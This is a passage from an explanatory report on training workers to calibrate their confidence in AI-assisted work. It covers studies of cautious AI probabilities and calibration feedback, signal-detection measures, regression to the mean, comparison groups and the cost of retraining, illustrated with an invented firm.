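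Only the novices who had seen cautious probabilities became better calibrated, although the other two groups had seen just as many right answers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* explains why the cautious version worked better. An AI that is 94% accurate should be nearly certain about most images, and its well-calibrated probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of them. The novices were only about 70% accurate, so the cautious AI was a better example for them to follow.

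Participants learned how cautious to be overall, but not which cells to doubt. The researchers checked this by statistically removing each person's general tendency to be too extreme or too cautious. The adjusted judgments were hardly more informative after practice than before, and they were no more informative in the group shown cautious probabilities than among people who had seen only the AI's verdicts. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks.

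A firm could have overconfident beginners practice with a cautious display that understates the AI's certainty. This display would probably be wrong for underconfident workers, who might become even less sure. The firm should tell trainees about the understatement and keep the accurate probabilities available. The paper warns against secretly misreporting them.

### Calibrating people before they see AI advice

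Ma and colleagues tested three ways to calibrate people's confidence in their predictions of other people's incomes. In an experiment with 241 people and no AI, some participants explained why each prediction might be wrong, some bet coins on their predictions, and some first made 20 practice predictions with feedback on their answers and calibration. Compared with an untrained group, the explanations and the feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting didn't. People found the explanations more mentally demanding, so a firm might save that method for its most important work.

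The researchers then tested the feedback in a study of 117 people who worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who had received feedback rejected good advice less often than the untrained group, but accepted bad advice about as often. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. When the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence, trained people made more errors than untrained people.

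Cau and Spano (2025) were less optimistic about feedback in *Beyond Awareness*. They gave 159 people similar training on the same kind of task, then had them make 20 more predictions with or without AI. People who worked without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Accuracy improved with AI, but calibration was better than without AI only when people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people moving their answers and confidence towards the AI's, not to critical assessment of its advice.

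The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues compared trained people with untrained people. Cau and Spano trained everyone and compared results during training with results afterwards. If the feedback worked within the first few predictions, their comparison would miss much of the benefit.

### Practice in finding the AI's errors

For workers like Ines, the best training material is probably the firm's own AI drafts whose errors somebody missed. Workers can check these drafts, mark the ones they think are faulty, and then learn what they overlooked and how they could have found it. The art history lecture suggests that this kind of instruction can improve discrimination, but none of these studies taught people where an AI fails and then measured discrimination in office work.

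The practice set needs sound drafts as well as faulty ones. Otherwise workers can score well by suspecting everything. Suppose a worker checks 20 faulty drafts and 40 sound ones before training, and a similar set afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts flagged | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Sound drafts flagged | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

She catches more errors, but mainly because she flags more drafts. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

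*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty drafts flagged) − *z*(share of sound drafts flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Her *d*′ was 1.28 before training and 1.23 after, so she is no better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. The training may still be worthwhile if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

### How to test whether training worked

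Workers with the worst results tend to improve even without training, though they are the ones a firm will want to train. Suppose the invented firm checks 20 outputs marked 95% from each of its 100 workers, and every worker's true accuracy is 85%. By chance, about 17 workers will have five or more errors. Their average accuracy in that sample will be about 72%, an apparent confidence gap of 23 points.

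If the firm sends those 17 people on a useless course and then checks new outputs, their accuracy will be about 85% and their gap about 10 points, so the course will seem to have removed more than half of their overconfidence. This effect, called regression to the mean, is weaker when workers really do differ, but it still occurs. A worker with 14 right out of 20 has a pooled estimate of 81%, by the earlier calculation, so the firm should expect about 81% on the next check without any training.

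The best protection is a comparison group. The firm can choose who needs training, train a random half now, and train the rest later. If the gap falls from 23 points to 7 in the trained half and from 23 to 10 in the half still waiting, the estimated effect of training is 3 points, not 16. If colleagues are likely to share what they learn, the firm should randomise whole teams.

In Stone and Opel's art history experiment, untrained students also became better at telling the periods apart on the easier slides, improving about 70% as much as the students who heard the lecture. Without this comparison group, the lecture would have been wrongly credited with all of the trained students' improvement on those slides.

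The firm also needs a fresh sample, because workers already know the answers for the outputs used in their feedback session. Reviewers who don't know which workers had the training should check work handed over after that session. A second sample a few months later would show whether the effect lasts.

The comparison should cover all confidence levels. Suppose that after training, workers mark 80% on 2,000 outputs they would previously have marked 95%, and that these outputs contain 500 of the 900 errors originally at the 95% level. Accuracy at the 95% level rises from 85% to 90%, and the firm's overall confidence gap falls from 6 points to 3. The confidence reports are more useful, but the firm still has 2,000 errors.

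The firm needs about 900 checks in each group, or nine months of its normal audit, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance threshold. A change in average confidence is much easier to detect because workers report their confidence for every output.

Asking trainees whether the course helped can't replace measuring their calibration. In Ma and colleagues' experiment without AI, the untrained group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful training groups rated theirs.

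### When to stop retraining

If a good session of calibration feedback has no effect, repeating it probably won't help, since most of the improvement in past studies came from the first round. A second attempt at training makes sense if the firm chose the wrong kind the first time, for example if it gave calibration feedback to workers who needed practice in checking.

Some problems require changing the task rather than training the worker. An analyst who has no access to a supplier's accounts can't verify its revenue, however well she has learned to check. The firm could give her access, have the AI link each figure to its source, or stop using AI for that part of the brief. Changing the task is also better when the AI model changes so often that lessons about its weaknesses soon go out of date.

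If the task can't change and the error rate stays above the break-even rate, the firm should make review permanent. With the earlier costs, the break-even rate is 7.1%, so training would have to cut the 15% error rate at the top confidence level by more than half. The art history lecture cut errors on the harder slides by a third, from 43% to 29%, among beginners with a lot to learn. The same proportional cut would lower the invented firm's error rate to 10%, which is still above the break-even rate.

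Training can still save more time than it takes, even when reviewers also check the work. A four-hour course for 100 workers takes 400 hours. Cutting the error rate from 15% to 10% would prevent 300 errors a month at the top level. Reviewers would have missed about 90 of these, and each missed error would have taken up five hours, so the course would save 450 hours a month. If the course prevented only one error in twenty, it would take about six months to save the 400 hours spent on it, and a new AI model might arrive before then.

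For a single worker, the firm can restart the sequential test after training, using only outputs produced since then. If Tomas completes the right kind of training and his score crosses the upper limit again, the firm should give him different tasks or keep reviewing his confident work.
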